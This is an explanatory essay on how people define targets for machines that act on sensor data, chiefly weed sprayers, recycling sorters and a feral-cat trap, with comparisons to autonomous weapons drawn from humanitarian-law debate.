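# Specifying legitimate targets for machines that act on what their sensors detect

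## What is a perception-driven actuator, and what is its target?

A perception-driven actuator is a machine that acts physically when its analysis of sensor data meets set conditions. Farmers use such machines to spray weeds, recycling plants to separate materials, conservation agencies to poison feral cats, and armed forces to shoot down missiles. In each case, people decide in advance what kind of thing the machine should act on, and sensors and software then find the individual targets. The people who build or buy the machine intend it to act on weeds, cats or missiles, but its sensors register only light, heat, pressure or movement.

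### From camera to nozzle

John Deere's spraying system, See & Spray, provides an example of one such decision. Suppose a seedling of Palmer amaranth, a troublesome weed in American soybean fields, stands between two crop rows as the sprayer approaches. A camera on the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, photographs it. According to *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025), the software estimates the probability that each pixel shows weed, crop or neither, and compares the result with a decision threshold, the score above which the machine treats something as a target. It then works out where the weed is relative to the moving boom and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach that spot.

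The operator can change the threshold with a setting called spray sensitivity. In 2022 the medium setting corresponded to a threshold of 0.7 and the lowest setting to 0.9. A seedling whose pixels scored 0.8 would therefore have received herbicide at medium sensitivity but not at the lowest.

Machines with quite different hardware share this chain from sensor through analysis to action. *A.R.I.S* (Talwar, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorter that Apple built for shredded electronics. Three cameras photograph fragments of metal, plastic and circuit board on a conveyor belt. A neural network draws a box around each fragment and assigns it a class, and the software drops any detection with a confidence below 0.5. The fragment's position across the belt determines which of 64 air-driven paddles will strike it, and its position along the belt determines when. To time the strike, the software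 adds the time the fragment needs to reach the edge, the time it needs to fall to the paddle, and a small correction the engineers found by testing. The paddle knocks the wanted fragment into one bin, and the rest fall into another.

The analysis can be much simpler than a neural network. The Felixer, an Australian trap for feral cats, originally relied on four laser sensors. In *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020), the ecologist Katherine Moseby explains that a passing cat breaks the two middle beams but not the top or bottom one. When the readings match this pattern and the timing of a cat's normal walk, the trap squirts poison gel onto the animal's flank, and the cat swallows it while grooming.

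### Acting on a "where and when" or on a "what"

A farmer with a hand-held sprayer and a farmer with See & Spray may put the same herbicide on the same weed. The difference between them is easiest to describe in terms from the debate over autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes set these out in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, a person judges that the intended target is in a certain place at a certain time, and applies force to that "where and when". The weapon needs no description of the target, which can be anything a person can locate. With a naval mine or a missile-defence system, people instead specify a "what", a pattern of sensor readings, and the weapon applies force wherever and whenever it detects that pattern within the area and period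 its user has allowed. Moyes took the contrast from remarks by the researcher Heather Roff at a 2016 meeting of experts.

The distinction also applies to civilian machines. Someone who sprays a whole field chooses where and when to spray. Someone who drives See & Spray over it still chooses the field and the hour, but the camera images determine which patches get herbicide. A worker who picks circuit boards off a belt by hand selects each one, while the operator of Apple's sorter selects a class of material and starts the belt. A ranger who leaves a Felixer in a clearing does not know which animal will set it off, or on which night. One mode can also gradually become the other. When Avent and colleagues set the sprayer's threshold to zero, it sprayed the entire area because everything qualified as something to spray, and the driver chose only where and when.

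Moyes notes an intermediate case: with some guided missiles, a person picks out a particular object, such as one radar signal among several, and the missile's sensors then steer it there. The machine determines the place and time of impact, but a person has chosen the object. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, draws a similar boundary. It does not classify a weapon as autonomous if the weapon merely locks on to a target someone has already defined, and it also excludes software that advises a human decision-maker.

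People disagree about whether a landmine and a weapon with modern image recognition belong in one category. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Germany distinguished "automatic" systems from "autonomous" ones, and in 2018 it joined France in arguing that the talks should cover only fully autonomous weapons, which in their view did not yet exist. Switzerland replied in effect that a very simple weapon can be highly autonomous in the functions that matter. Moyes concedes that some systems are much more predictable than others and that this is important, but points out that both sides are describing machines that apply force in response to sensor readings, with no person in between. The ICRC likewise classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The broad category is more useful for examining how people specify a target, since a pressure plate and a neural network both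 need a rule for when to act.

### Three meanings of "target"

People use the word "target" for at least three things. A legitimate target is something the machine may rightly act on, given the purpose, rules and law that govern its use. The intended target set contains the things the machine's designers or users want it to act on. The target profile is the set of conditions on sensor data that make the machine act. Moyes paired the terms "target profile" and "intended target set" to propose rules for weapons, and the ICRC now uses "generalized target profiles" in its own definition.

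Landmines show most plainly how much a target profile can differ from the intended target. Treaties define an anti-personnel mine by its design purpose, which is to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. In Moyes's example, the mechanism is a spring that gives way under more than about 10 kg, so the whole target profile is a weight above that threshold. The enemy soldier whom the mine's users had in mind fits this profile, but so do a farmer, a goat and a passing car. An anti-vehicle mine has a profile of more than about 150 kg. Anything that fits this profile also fits the first, and neither weight range is equivalent to "soldier" or "tank". These figures are only indicative. In *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes puts the trigger for anti-vehicle mines lower, at perhaps 30 or 50 kg and upwards.

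Even the 150 kg figure does not exclude people. A pressure plate measures downward force, not body weight, and the force rises when someone lands on it. For research published by the British charity Landmine Action in 2001, biomechanics specialists at Loughborough University measured ordinary movements. Moyes reports that they found that a skipping child can easily exceed the force that sets off a common anti-vehicle mine.

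Civilian profiles also differ from their intended sets, but in milder ways. NIST's *How Do Recycling Facilities Sort Different Kinds of Plastic?* explains that sorting plants identify plastics by the infrared light they reflect. This method separates drinks bottles (PET) from milk jugs (HDPE) very well, but struggles to separate HDPE from LDPE, which is used for bags and films, because both consist of the same repeating molecular unit. A plant operator may want only HDPE, but a profile based on these readings will also match some LDPE.

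An intended set can also differ from the set of legitimate targets before any sensor is involved. John Deere's *See & Spray*, the product page for the current system, lists wheat and barley among the supported crops, with the note "broadleaf weeds only". A grass weed in a wheat field harms the crop like any other weed, and a farmer would be right to kill it, but the designers have left it out of the intended set. An intended set can also include illegitimate targets. A weapon's users may intend it to strike enemy soldiers, but some of those soldiers will be *hors de combat*, out of the fight through wounds or surrender, and the law forbids attacking them.

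Whether a profile picks out legitimate targets depends heavily on what else is around. John Deere's first product in this line, See & Spray Select, has about the simplest profile a sprayer could have. According to Sprayers 101's *John Deere See & Spray Select*, the system treats any spot of green as a plant and opens a nozzle. That works in a bare field before planting, because nobody wants any of the plants there, but in a standing crop the same profile would include the crop. Later versions address this with a separate model for each crop. In a cornfield, a John Deere manager says in The Messenger's *John Deere* (2025), the system in effect answers the question "Is it corn, or is it not corn?" It therefore sprays soybean plants that have seeded themselves among the corn, as the farmer wants, although soybeans may be the crop in the next field.

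Moyes calls a target profile "a bundle of assumptions" about the outside world, and he gives this as the reason to limit where and for how long a machine may run. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a machine was developed or tested and those in which people use it. They use "conditions of use" for the places, times, settings and surroundings for which someone has established the machine's performance. The Felixer trap's laser pattern came from the Australian desert. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) reports that after land managers took the trap to Kangaroo Island and to tropical rainforest, it fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, all of which can resemble a cat in shape and movement.

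### Counting the outcomes

Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the thing is a legitimate target and whether the machine acts on it. The following invented counts are for a sprayer that passes over 10,000 plants.

| | Machine sprays | Machine does not spray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed | 900 (correct action) | 100 (missed target) | 1,000 |
| Crop plant | 180 (wrong action) | 8,820 (correctly left alone) | 9,000 |

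Recall is the share of true targets that the machine acts on, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it acts on, here 180 of 9,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of its actions that fall on true targets, here 900 of 1,080, or about 83%. The base rate is the share of true targets among everything the machine encounters, which is 10% in this field.

Precision depends on the base rate, and the dependence is strong enough to mislead. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

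precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Now suppose the same sprayer, with the same recall and false-positive rate, enters a field with only 100 weeds among 10,000 plants. It sprays 90 weeds and 198 crop plants, and its precision drops to 31% because weeds are rarer. Moyes makes the same point about a munition that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines and can strike only once. Its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

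Changing the decision threshold moves recall and the false-positive rate in the same direction. Lowering it can add both correct actions and wrong ones, so where to set it depends on how serious each kind of error is.

Filling in such a table for a real machine takes some ingenuity. Avent and colleagues put blue dye in the herbicide, marked 7,971 weeds with numbered stakes before spraying, and afterwards checked each weed for dye. Because they staked only weeds, this measures recall but not the false-positive rate. It also counts some accidental hits as detections, since a small weed can catch the spray meant for a larger neighbour. Moyes warns of a similar gap in weapons testing, because a commander would have no idea what else might trigger a heat-seeking profile that had been tested only on armoured vehicles.

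Sorting plants can inspect both output streams. The method in *Bayesian Optimization of Process Parameters of a Sensor-Based Sorting System* (2025) uses sensors downstream of the sorter to count the objects of each class in each stream, and computes recall from the counts. These sensors can also misclassify objects, but the paper treats their errors as rare enough to neglect. Checking after sorting is worthwhile because sorting adds errors of its own. Even when the detector identifies a fragment correctly, the paddle can miss it or catch its neighbour. Talwar and colleagues report 90% precision for their detector but 84% purity for the sorted material, though the two figures measure different things.

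All of these measures also depend on how a target is defined. If a tester labels a grass weed in wheat as "not a target" because the product covers only broadleaf weeds, leaving it unsprayed counts as a success. If the tester instead labels plants by what the farmer would rightly want dead, the unsprayed weed counts as a missed target and lowers recall. A published recall figure therefore means little unless readers know who labelled the targets and which of the three meanings they used.

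### What changes when the machine acts

Software that only labels pictures has the same four kinds of outcome, and the arithmetic is the same. But a person can correct a wrong label later, while an act may be impossible to undo. PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020), from an Australian pest-management service, gives the dose as 8 mg of the poison 1080, and Moseby says that death sometimes follows within two hours. Reardon-Smith found that users of the newer Felixers, which add a camera and image recognition, generally run the trap for several months in a mode that only takes photographs, then arm it once it has stopped mistaking other animals for cats. Other wrong acts can be corrected or do little harm. An operator can send a misplaced fragment of circuit board round the belt again. In the trials by Avent and colleagues, the soybean and cotton varieties were resistant to the main herbicide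 in the targeted spray, so a wrong action would mainly have wasted chemical.

There is also very little time to intervene. Raine (2021) reports in *See and Spray springs from river of technical invention* that the spray reaches a weed 200 milliseconds after a camera sees it. At the machine's top speed of 12 miles per hour, the boom travels about a metre in that time. Apple's sorter needs roughly 60 milliseconds to process a frame and 20 to extend a paddle. An operator cannot review individual decisions at that pace, but can stop the machine after noticing a run of mistakes. Weapons vary more. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines as the notable exception.

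A small error rate matters when a machine makes many decisions. If a machine has a one in a thousand chance of acting wrongly on each non-target it meets, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong action after a thousand such encounters is about 63%. Moyes argues on these grounds that a commander should control how many times a weapon may apply force within a single attack. In practice the errors are often not independent, because many machines run the same software. MachineFinder's *John Deere Enhances See & Spray Technology* reports that nearly all of the company's new crop models will also run on its existing Premium and Ultimate sprayers, and the manager who spoke to The Messenger put the area covered in one year at more than a million acres. If a model mistakes a harmless plant for a weed, every sprayer running it is liable to spray that plant wherever it grows,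 until someone notices the error and changes the software.

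## How is a target definition written so that a machine can apply it?

Before a sprayer can kill the weeds in a soybean field and spare the crop, somebody has to decide which plants count as weeds, and labellers have to mark those plants in thousands of photographs. Engineers then choose which classes their software will distinguish and how much ground to spray around each detection. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so if nobody tells the labellers that maize can be a weed, the model trained on their labels will not treat it as one, however good the cameras are.

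### What the grower wants dead

Whether a plant is a weed depends on the plant, the crop around it and the farmer's aim. Maize that sprouts among soybeans from grain left by last year's harvest is a weed, and so are self-seeded soybeans in a maize field. Farmers call these plants volunteers and want them removed. A close-up photograph of a seedling is therefore not enough to determine whether it is a weed.

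The grower is therefore the natural person to make the first decision. Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues (2025) tested AutoWeed, a camera-guided sprayer, on sugarcane farms in Queensland. In *Precision robotic spot-spraying*, they report that they consulted the growers when choosing targets and gave priority to weeds that did the most harm and cost the most to spray. In four of the six trials the target was nutgrass, a sedge that resembles young sugarcane and needs an expensive selective herbicide. The other two trials took place in mung beans, which the growers plant in rotation with cane. There the team put all grasses in one class and all broadleaf weeds in another, because each group needed its own herbicide, regardless of species.

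Later tests will not reveal a mistake in the target definition. A sprayer built for nutgrass can hit every nutgrass plant in the paddock while an unlisted weed spreads along the rows.

### Inclusions, exclusions and unknowns

Whoever designs the product or the image collection then has to turn its purpose into a definition precise enough to classify each plant. A usable definition lists what counts as a target and what does not, and gives a rule for plants that nobody can identify. *The CropAndWeed Dataset* (Steininger, Trondl et al., 2023) distinguishes 74 kinds of plant in about 8,000 photographs of Austrian farms and specially planted plots. Sixteen are crops, and the other 58 count as weeds because people do not normally cultivate them. A fallback class called "Vegetation" covers any plant that is smaller than 16 by 16 pixels or too unclear to name. About 30% of the 112,000 labelled plants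 are in this class.

This definition classifies plants by species, so it treats volunteer maize as a crop wherever maize is on the crop list. One remedy is to label plants by species and decide separately for each field which species are crops and which are weeds. Steininger and colleagues designed their labels to be regrouped in this way and defined 20 versions of the collection. An agronomist could class maize as a weed in a version for soybean fields and as a crop in a version for maize fields, without anyone relabelling a photograph.

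*iNatAg* (2025), a collection of 4.7 million plant images, criticises most earlier collections for recording the species without noting whether it behaves as a crop or a weed. Labels that record only "weed" are harder to repair, because someone has to go back to the pictures to identify the species. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) draws on seven public collections, one of which labels a single species, Palmer amaranth, while another merges eight weed species into one class, "weed". A developer who trained one model on both could teach it to treat the same plant as a target in one image and as background in another.

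### The labelling guide

A neural network learns the definition of a target only from labelled images, so the people who organise the labelling write a guide that turns the written definition into instructions on what to mark, how precisely to mark it, and what to do when in doubt. For *Global rice multiclass segmentation dataset (RiceSEG)*, eleven trained volunteers, mostly graduate students of agronomy, worked from written explanations and sample images of six classes, including weeds and withered vegetation. Labelling and checking took 3,240 hours.

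How much detail the labels need depends on what the machine will do. The AutoWeed labellers divided each picture into four tiles and recorded only whether each tile contained a target weed, at about 2,000 tiles an hour. The weed's position within the tile did not matter, because in the field each tile is covered by one nozzle that wets its whole width. For *PhenoBench* (2023), nine people spent 800 hours outlining individual sugar beets and weeds, and four more revised the result. Outlines are worth the extra work for a tool that must strike the plant itself.

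Guides differ most in how they treat doubtful plants, and the differences affect what the model learns:

- The experts who labelled *Ground-based imagery dataset for early weed classification in tomato crops* left uncertain or poorly visible plants unmarked. Training an ordinary object detector treats everything unmarked as background, so this practice can teach the model to ignore such plants.
- The labellers of *WE3DS* put them in a void class, which later steps skip. The model then learns nothing about them in either direction.
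- *WeedsGalore* (2025), a collection of drone images of maize fields, has a class called "weed other" for rare species and for young weeds too alike to separate. This works as long as the labellers are sure that the plant is not maize.
- For *Manually annotated and curated dataset of diverse weed species*, labellers wrote just "weed", followed each plant through later images, and had an expert name it afterwards. This costs the most, but it yields a correct name for the seedling at the size at which a sprayer has to deal with it.

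### Where labellers disagree

Two people who follow the same guide can still mark different things. In *Outdoor Plant Segmentation With Deep Learning for High-Throughput Field Phenotyping*, Zenkl, Timofte and colleagues (2022) had two labellers each outline the wheat in the same four photographs twice. The outlines nearly coincided in soft light, but the labellers agreed less where there were deep shadows, thin leaves or tissue that might be dead. Each labeller matched their own earlier attempt better than the other person's, and Zenkl and colleagues suggest that the two held different but stable views of what belongs to a plant. Checking labellers against their own earlier work would not reveal this kind of disagreement, though four photographs are too few to show how common it is.

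People tend to agree better on whether a target is present than on where it ends. In *AgroGround* (2026), two annotators looked for symptoms on crop plants in 500 images. They disagreed on whether there was anything to mark in only three images, but agreed less closely on its extent. For *A time-resolved image-environment dataset for tatsoi growth monitoring and intelligent phytoprotection benchmarking*, two people outlined a leafy vegetable, and on average the area both marked was 84% of the area marked by at least one of them. A sprayer can tolerate such differences in outline if it wets a strip much wider than the plant.

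People can also disagree about whether something is present. *SeagrassFinder* (2024) reports that 19 labellers agreed with one another 76% of the time on average about whether underwater photographs contained eelgrass, and that the less experienced labellers were not the ones who agreed less. Experience may matter more when people judge quantity. In *Use of an AI-based annotation tool reduces inter-observer error*, Virili, Falcon and colleagues asked an expert and a novice to estimate by eye the weed cover in the same plots. Five weeks after the crops emerged, the novice's estimates averaged 15.3% and the expert's 7.2%. Nobody measured the true cover, and only one expert and one novice took part.

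Much of the disagreement between labellers is about whether to name a thing at all. For *SatoyamaCT* (2026), two people labelled 1,000 night-time pictures of wildlife on Japanese farmland and disagreed on 223. In 190 of those, at least one person chose "unknown" or "false detection". Most often, one called a blurred animal unknown and the other called it a sika deer. When both named a species, they agreed 95% of the time. A labelling guide for weeds should therefore state how much of a plant must be visible before labellers name it.

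Fewer, broader classes also help. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), pairs of people who sorted images into five ordered classes, such as "clear" and "cloudy", chose the same class only 47% of the time. A division into good and poor, however, matched the reference labels about 90% of the time. The paper recommends making classes no finer than people can agree on. A soybean sprayer whose herbicide kills everything except the crop may need only two classes, "soybean" and "other plant".

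Label errors also limit how good a model can be shown to be. Suppose that each labeller answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

An agreement of 76% corresponds to *e* ≈ 14%, so a flawless model tested against one such labeller's answers would score only 86%. Independent errors partly cancel out over a large training set, so the model may be more accurate than its labels. Shared errors do not cancel out, so if every labeller mistakes young nutgrass for sugarcane, the model will too, and a test labelled by the same people will count the mistake as correct.

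Steininger and colleagues had several annotators vote on batches with many ambiguous plants, which guards against individual mistakes. They also sowed known species in their own plots, so they knew what each seedling was before it was large enough to recognise. This guards against mistakes that annotators share as well as individual ones.

### Three profiles for one field

Engineers next decide which differences the sensors and software will test, and the choice of sensor limits their options. Kool, de Jonge and Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Smart Soybean Production in Brazil*, report four years of trials with WEED-IT, a sensor that measures the faint glow chlorophyll gives off under light. They set a threshold just above the readings from bare soil and counted anything higher as a plant. With this sensor alone, the target profile is "anything green on bare soil", as on See & Spray Select, and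 the farmer completes the definition by choosing a field with no crop in it.

Kool and colleagues added position to the target definition so that the same sensor could be used among growing soybeans. Brazilian farmers often drive at an angle across the rows. At 30 degrees, with rows 45 cm apart, the sensor crosses a row every 90 cm, and its signal rises and falls at that interval. A Fourier analysis, which finds repeating patterns in a signal, recovers the interval from the last three metres of driving and predicts where the rows will be over the next two metres. Any plant matter the sensor finds away from a predicted row counts as a weed. Position is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the property that makes something a target. This proxy misses weeds growing in a row and wrongly targets stray soybeans between rows. It also needs an even crop, and bad weather and grazing animals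 had left the trial plots patchy. The trials showed that the software can locate rows, but the final year's records of weed positions were too imprecise to show how many weeds it would find.

The third profile relies on learned recognition. John Deere's system, for example, scores each pixel as weed, crop or neither. An unfamiliar seedling might score 0.6 for weed and 0.3 for crop. In the 2022 trials by Avent and colleagues, the sprayer would have treated that seedling at the highest sensitivity, where the threshold was 0.4, but not at medium, where it was 0.7. The operator who chooses the sensitivity therefore decides how the machine handles unknowns, whatever the written definition prescribes.

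The three profiles treat the same plants differently:

| Profile | Volunteer maize between rows | Weed in the row | Soybean in the row | Stray soybean between rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything green | Sprayed | Sprayed | Sprayed | Sprayed |
| Anything outside the row | Sprayed | Left alone | Left alone | Sprayed |
| Learned recognition | Sprayed if the labels count maize as a weed | Sprayed if visible and recognised | Left alone if recognised | Left alone if recognised |

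Learned recognition can in principle get all four right, but only if the labels and images are good enough. In the same trials, the sprayer using it treated 94.9% of weeds within or beneath the crop canopy and 96.1% of weeds between rows, after adjustment for other factors. Both figures include accidental hits.

Accuracy also depends on which classes the engineers choose. Steininger and colleagues trained some models to find a single crop and others to find the crop and, as a separate class, all other plants. The models with the extra class averaged 63.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection, compared with 57.3 for the others. The researchers conclude that a model finds crops better when it has also learned what weeds look like.

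Developers can also combine position and appearance. *Unsupervised semantic label generation in agricultural fields* uses crop rows to label training images automatically. The software labels a plant as a weed only if it stands far from any row, and excludes doubtful plants nearer the row from training. An earlier automatic method that did not exclude doubtful plants confused substantially more weeds with crops. The row rule is too crude to control a sprayer on its own, but it can supply reliable examples for training a model to recognise weeds anywhere.

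### From pixel to nozzle

Once the software has classified some pixels as weed, it must convert them into an area of ground. Simple geometry shows how much John Deere's rule of opening every nozzle within reach enlarges the target. Spray leaves a nozzle as a widening fan. Avent and colleagues used nozzles 38 cm apart with fans of at least 100 degrees, and *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* (2023) gives half a metre above the crop as the recommended height for a boom. If droplets travelled in straight lines, a 100-degree fan at that distance would be

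2 × 50 cm × tan 50° ≈ 119 cm

wide. A weed directly under one nozzle would also lie within reach of the nozzles on either side, so the software would open all three. Together they would wet a strip about 195 cm across, for a weed that might measure 2 cm.

The edge of a single spray fan delivers less herbicide than the middle, and Avent and colleagues warn that low doses may speed the evolution of herbicide resistance in weeds. Overlapping fans raise the dose and also hit weeds that the software failed to detect. Narrower fans or single nozzles would use less herbicide but could increase the number of missed targets.

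The spray also extends along the direction of travel. AutoWeed takes 58 milliseconds from taking a picture to opening a valve, and at 8 km/h it moves 13 cm in that time. The engineers wanted the nozzle fully open before it passed over the weed and still open afterwards, so they kept it on for 0.45 seconds, which sprays a strip about a metre long. On a See & Spray, the operator can adjust these margins, which John Deere calls buffers. In one job described in Sprayers101's *Green-on-Green in Ontario*, contractor Todd Frey went over a 125-acre maize field to kill thistles with sensitivity and buffers both set to medium, and the machine sprayed 25.8% of the field.

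Engineers can estimate the effect of nozzle width before they build anything. *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* divides photographs of sugar beet fields into *n* strips, one for each nozzle. If *H* is the height of the photograph and *w* is the width of the box around a detected weed, each strip that the box touches receives a patch of spray measuring *H*/*n* in one direction and the larger of *H*/*n* and *w* in the other. With *H* at 38 cm and a single nozzle, a weed 2 cm square receives a patch 38 cm square, about 360 times its own area. With four nozzles, the patch is 9.5 cm square, about 23 times the weed's area, or twice that if the weed straddles two strips. In the most favourable results, the simulated sprayer covered 93% of the weeds while wetting 30% of the ground. The 93% includes undetected weeds that happened to be inside patches sprayed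 for other plants.

A rule that protects something has to apply to the ground a nozzle can wet, because the spray reaches far beyond what the sensor detected. If the software only recognises the protected thing and leaves it out of the target class, the spray can still hit it.

### Conditions of use

The definition is complete only when it includes where and when it applies. Developers know some of these conditions. Before each AutoWeed trial, the team photographed the paddock and trained a model on those pictures, so its accuracy figures apply to that place, that growth stage and speeds up to 8 km/h. Kool and colleagues found that their method could work only from about two weeks after planting, when the sensor could detect the soybeans, until the leaves of neighbouring rows met and hid the ground. Avent and colleagues note that software updates can also change performance, which is a reason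 to name the software version in the definition.

Regulators set other conditions through herbicide labels. According to Sprayers101, most Australian labels for these machines tell the operator to spray the whole field when weeds cover more than 30% of it. Most Canadian labels are written for spraying the whole field and do not specify how concentrated a mixture may be for spot spraying. An operator can follow such a label exactly and still leave too much residue in the soil for the next crop.

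### A definition for a soybean sprayer

Suppose a grower in Illinois plants soybeans after maize, using a variety that tolerates the herbicide glufosinate, and fills the sprayer's tank with glufosinate. A target definition for this field could read as follows.

1. The purpose is to kill plants that compete with this season's soybeans before they grow taller than 8 cm, because glufosinate controls larger weeds poorly.
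2. Every living plant inside the mapped crop area is a target unless it is a soybean. Maize is a target.
3. Soybeans are not targets, whatever their size, colour or health. Nothing outside the crop area is a target.
4. A plant inside the crop area that nobody can identify is a target.
5. The sprayer opens every nozzle that can reach the target, except a nozzle whose spray could land outside the crop area.
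6. The definition holds for glufosinate-tolerant soybeans, from 14 days after planting until the canopy closes, with the software version that the supplier tested in such fields.

Volunteer maize is a target under the second clause. Labellers mark it as maize, and the soybean version of the class list puts maize under "weed". The herbicide must also be one that kills it. The maize hybrids that Avent and colleagues planted all tolerated glyphosate, another common herbicide, so glyphosate probably wouldn't kill their volunteers. If last year's hybrid also tolerated glufosinate, the grower would need a different chemical, but the definition would still be right. Last year's soybeans are a harder case because they look the same as this year's, and the third clause excludes them from the targets.

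The labelling guide also has to include weeds under the crop canopy as targets, since the rule in the tomato collection would leave them unmarked. Labellers should mark the visible parts of these weeds pixel by pixel and should not guess at the rest. *Soybean Field Weed Segmentation and Prescription Map Generation* (2026) uses pixel labelling because soybean seedlings and weeds overlap so much that a detector has trouble separating individual plants, and a box around such a weed would contain a good deal of soybean. A weed that the leaves hide completely cannot appear in the labels, so testers should part the leaves when they count missed targets. Otherwise, the sprayer's recall will look better than it is.

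Under the fourth clause, the machine sprays any seedling too small to identify. If the seedling is a soybean, it will survive, because this variety tolerates the herbicide. If it is Palmer amaranth, it can grow as much as 29 cm in a week and soon be beyond control. Labellers still put such seedlings in a void class, to keep their guesses out of the training data. The engineers apply the clause separately, by having the software spray any green patch that it cannot confidently classify as soybean. The operator of a commercial sprayer can only approximate this, by choosing a high sensitivity setting. Testers can find out what a seedling was by marking its spot on an unsprayed strip and coming back a week later.

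A protected wild plant at the field edge belongs to a protected class, a kind of thing the machine must not act on. Recognition is a poor safeguard here because a rare plant appears in few training images, and software that sprays whatever is not soybean would spray this plant too. The third clause therefore relies on a map, and the fifth clause applies the map to the nozzles. With the fans calculated above, spraying a weed 50 cm inside the boundary could put spray almost 50 cm beyond the boundary, and wind could carry droplets further. The grower has to leave some weeds along the edge or pull them by hand. If the protected plant grows among the soybeans, someone must find it before spraying and draw an exclusion zone around it on the map.

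The sprayer should leave diseased soybeans alone because they are still soybeans. A labelling guide can easily mislead labellers on this point. Zenkl and colleagues told their labellers to mark only living, active wheat tissue and to class dead plants with the soil, and doubtful tissue was one of the things that lowered agreement. Soybean labellers should be told explicitly to identify the species and ignore the plant's health, and the training images should include soybeans that are yellow, wilted or half eaten. A separate class for diseased plants would add disagreement without changing what the sprayer does. A grower who wants to remove infected soybeans to stop a disease from spreading would need a different definition and a herbicide that this variety does not tolerate.

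## What if the property that makes something a target cannot be seen?

Labellers can mark the weeds in a photograph of a soybean field because weeds and soybeans look different, at least to a trained eye. Recyclers who want to turn old packaging into new food packaging need to know what each package held, but a water bottle and a shampoo bottle may both be made of PET. Sorting plants therefore rely on proxies, such as a bottle's shape, a mark on it or the place it came from. Weapons designers have a similar difficulty, since a person's status under the law of war is not visible either.

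A proxy can fail even when the machine detects it perfectly. If someone has kept paint thinner in a water bottle, a sorter that correctly recognises the bottle will still be wrong about its contents, even with a sharper camera.

In the food-packaging examples below, the target is a non-food package, which the sorter ejects. A wrong ejection throws away a good food package, and a missed target leaves a shampoo bottle in the material for new drinks bottles.

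### What a bottle absorbs

The shampoo bottle usually starts out as fit for food as the water bottle. *Scientific Guidance on the criteria for the evaluation and on the preparation* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2024), a document on PET recycling for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), cites the plastics industry's assurance that all PET packaging resin European manufacturers sell in the EU is food grade. The bottles become different later, as the plastic absorbs small amounts of their contents.

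Franz and Welle (2020), in *Contamination Levels in Recollected PET Bottles from Non-Food Applications*, measured these residues in 36 empty containers from German households. One shampoo bottle contained about 1,100 mg of ethanol per kilogram of plastic, and a cleaning-product bottle contained 120 mg/kg of the solvent 2-butanone. Most other substances were below 10 mg/kg.

A laboratory can therefore detect some of a bottle's history, but too slowly to keep up with a conveyor belt. Franz and Welle heated each one-gram sample at 200 °C for an hour before analysing the vapour. The residues also don't cleanly separate food bottles from non-food bottles. Franz and Welle cite Bayer's American measurements of washed flakes, the chips that recyclers make by shredding bottles. Flakes from deposit schemes, nearly all of them from food bottles, contained about 28 mg/kg of absorbed substances in total,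 and flakes from non-food bottles contained 39 mg/kg. Flavourings such as limonene were prominent in both. Regulators worry about harmful chemicals getting into someone's drink, and whether a bottle held something other than food is thus itself a proxy for that risk.

### Recognising the product

One way round the problem is to recognise the product and infer what it contained. TOMRA, which makes sorting machines, acknowledges that food and non-food packages are often made of the same material and look very similar. Its system combines near-infrared sensors, which identify the plastic, with a neural network that recognises objects. Such a network can learn that a particular bottle and label belong to a brand of mouthwash.

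TOMRA claims purity above 95% for this system in customers' plants in Britain and continental Europe. The packaging company Amcor, which uses it in Britain and Ireland, claims at least 95% of its feedstock is suitable for food contact, according to the trade publication Resource Recycling. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures. Readers can also tell little about the sorter from them without knowing what went into it, because a plant whose input contains 4% non-food packaging would have 96% purity without any sorting.

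Recognition fails when a label has come off, when a bale press has crushed the bottle, or when a company sells a cleaning product in a bottle shaped like one for drinks. A network can also misclassify a new package design that wasn't in its training data. Recognition is impossible after shredding, because flakes have neither shape nor label. Many recyclers buy washed flakes on the open market, and Franz and Welle doubt that anyone can tell which of these came from food bottles. The bottles therefore have to be sorted before they are shredded, often at a plant that the recycler doesn't own.

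### Marking packages in advance

A manufacturer could instead put a code on the package, or a tracer in the plastic, so that a sensor can read the package's intended use directly. Marking food packages and ejecting everything else is safer than marking non-food packages, because a missing mark then wastes some good plastic rather than letting a shampoo bottle through. But it wastes a lot of material until nearly all food manufacturers take part.

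A mark also shows only what a package was meant to hold. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/1616* (2022), which governs recycled plastic in contact with food, addresses this in closed recycling schemes by controlling how marked articles are used. Each article carries a visible, indelible mark unique to its scheme. Food businesses may use it only for the foods it is intended for, and must remove it from the scheme if anything else contaminates it. The closed-loop technology the regulation allows also excludes articles collected from consumers. These controls make the mark reasonable evidence of what an article has held. Nobody can enforce them in a private kitchen, where someone may put paint thinner in a marked water bottle.

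Shredding separates flakes from a printed mark as well as from a label. A tracer mixed into the plastic might survive shredding, but it might also survive recycling and end up in a new bottle with a different use.

### Controlling where the waste comes from

The remaining approach is to collect packaging in a way that keeps most non-food items out. A deposit scheme that accepts only drinks bottles does this without needing a sensor to recognise mouthwash bottles. In the American measurements that Franz and Welle cite, deposit collections were nearly 100% food containers, while non-food containers made up between 0.04% and 6% of kerbside collections.

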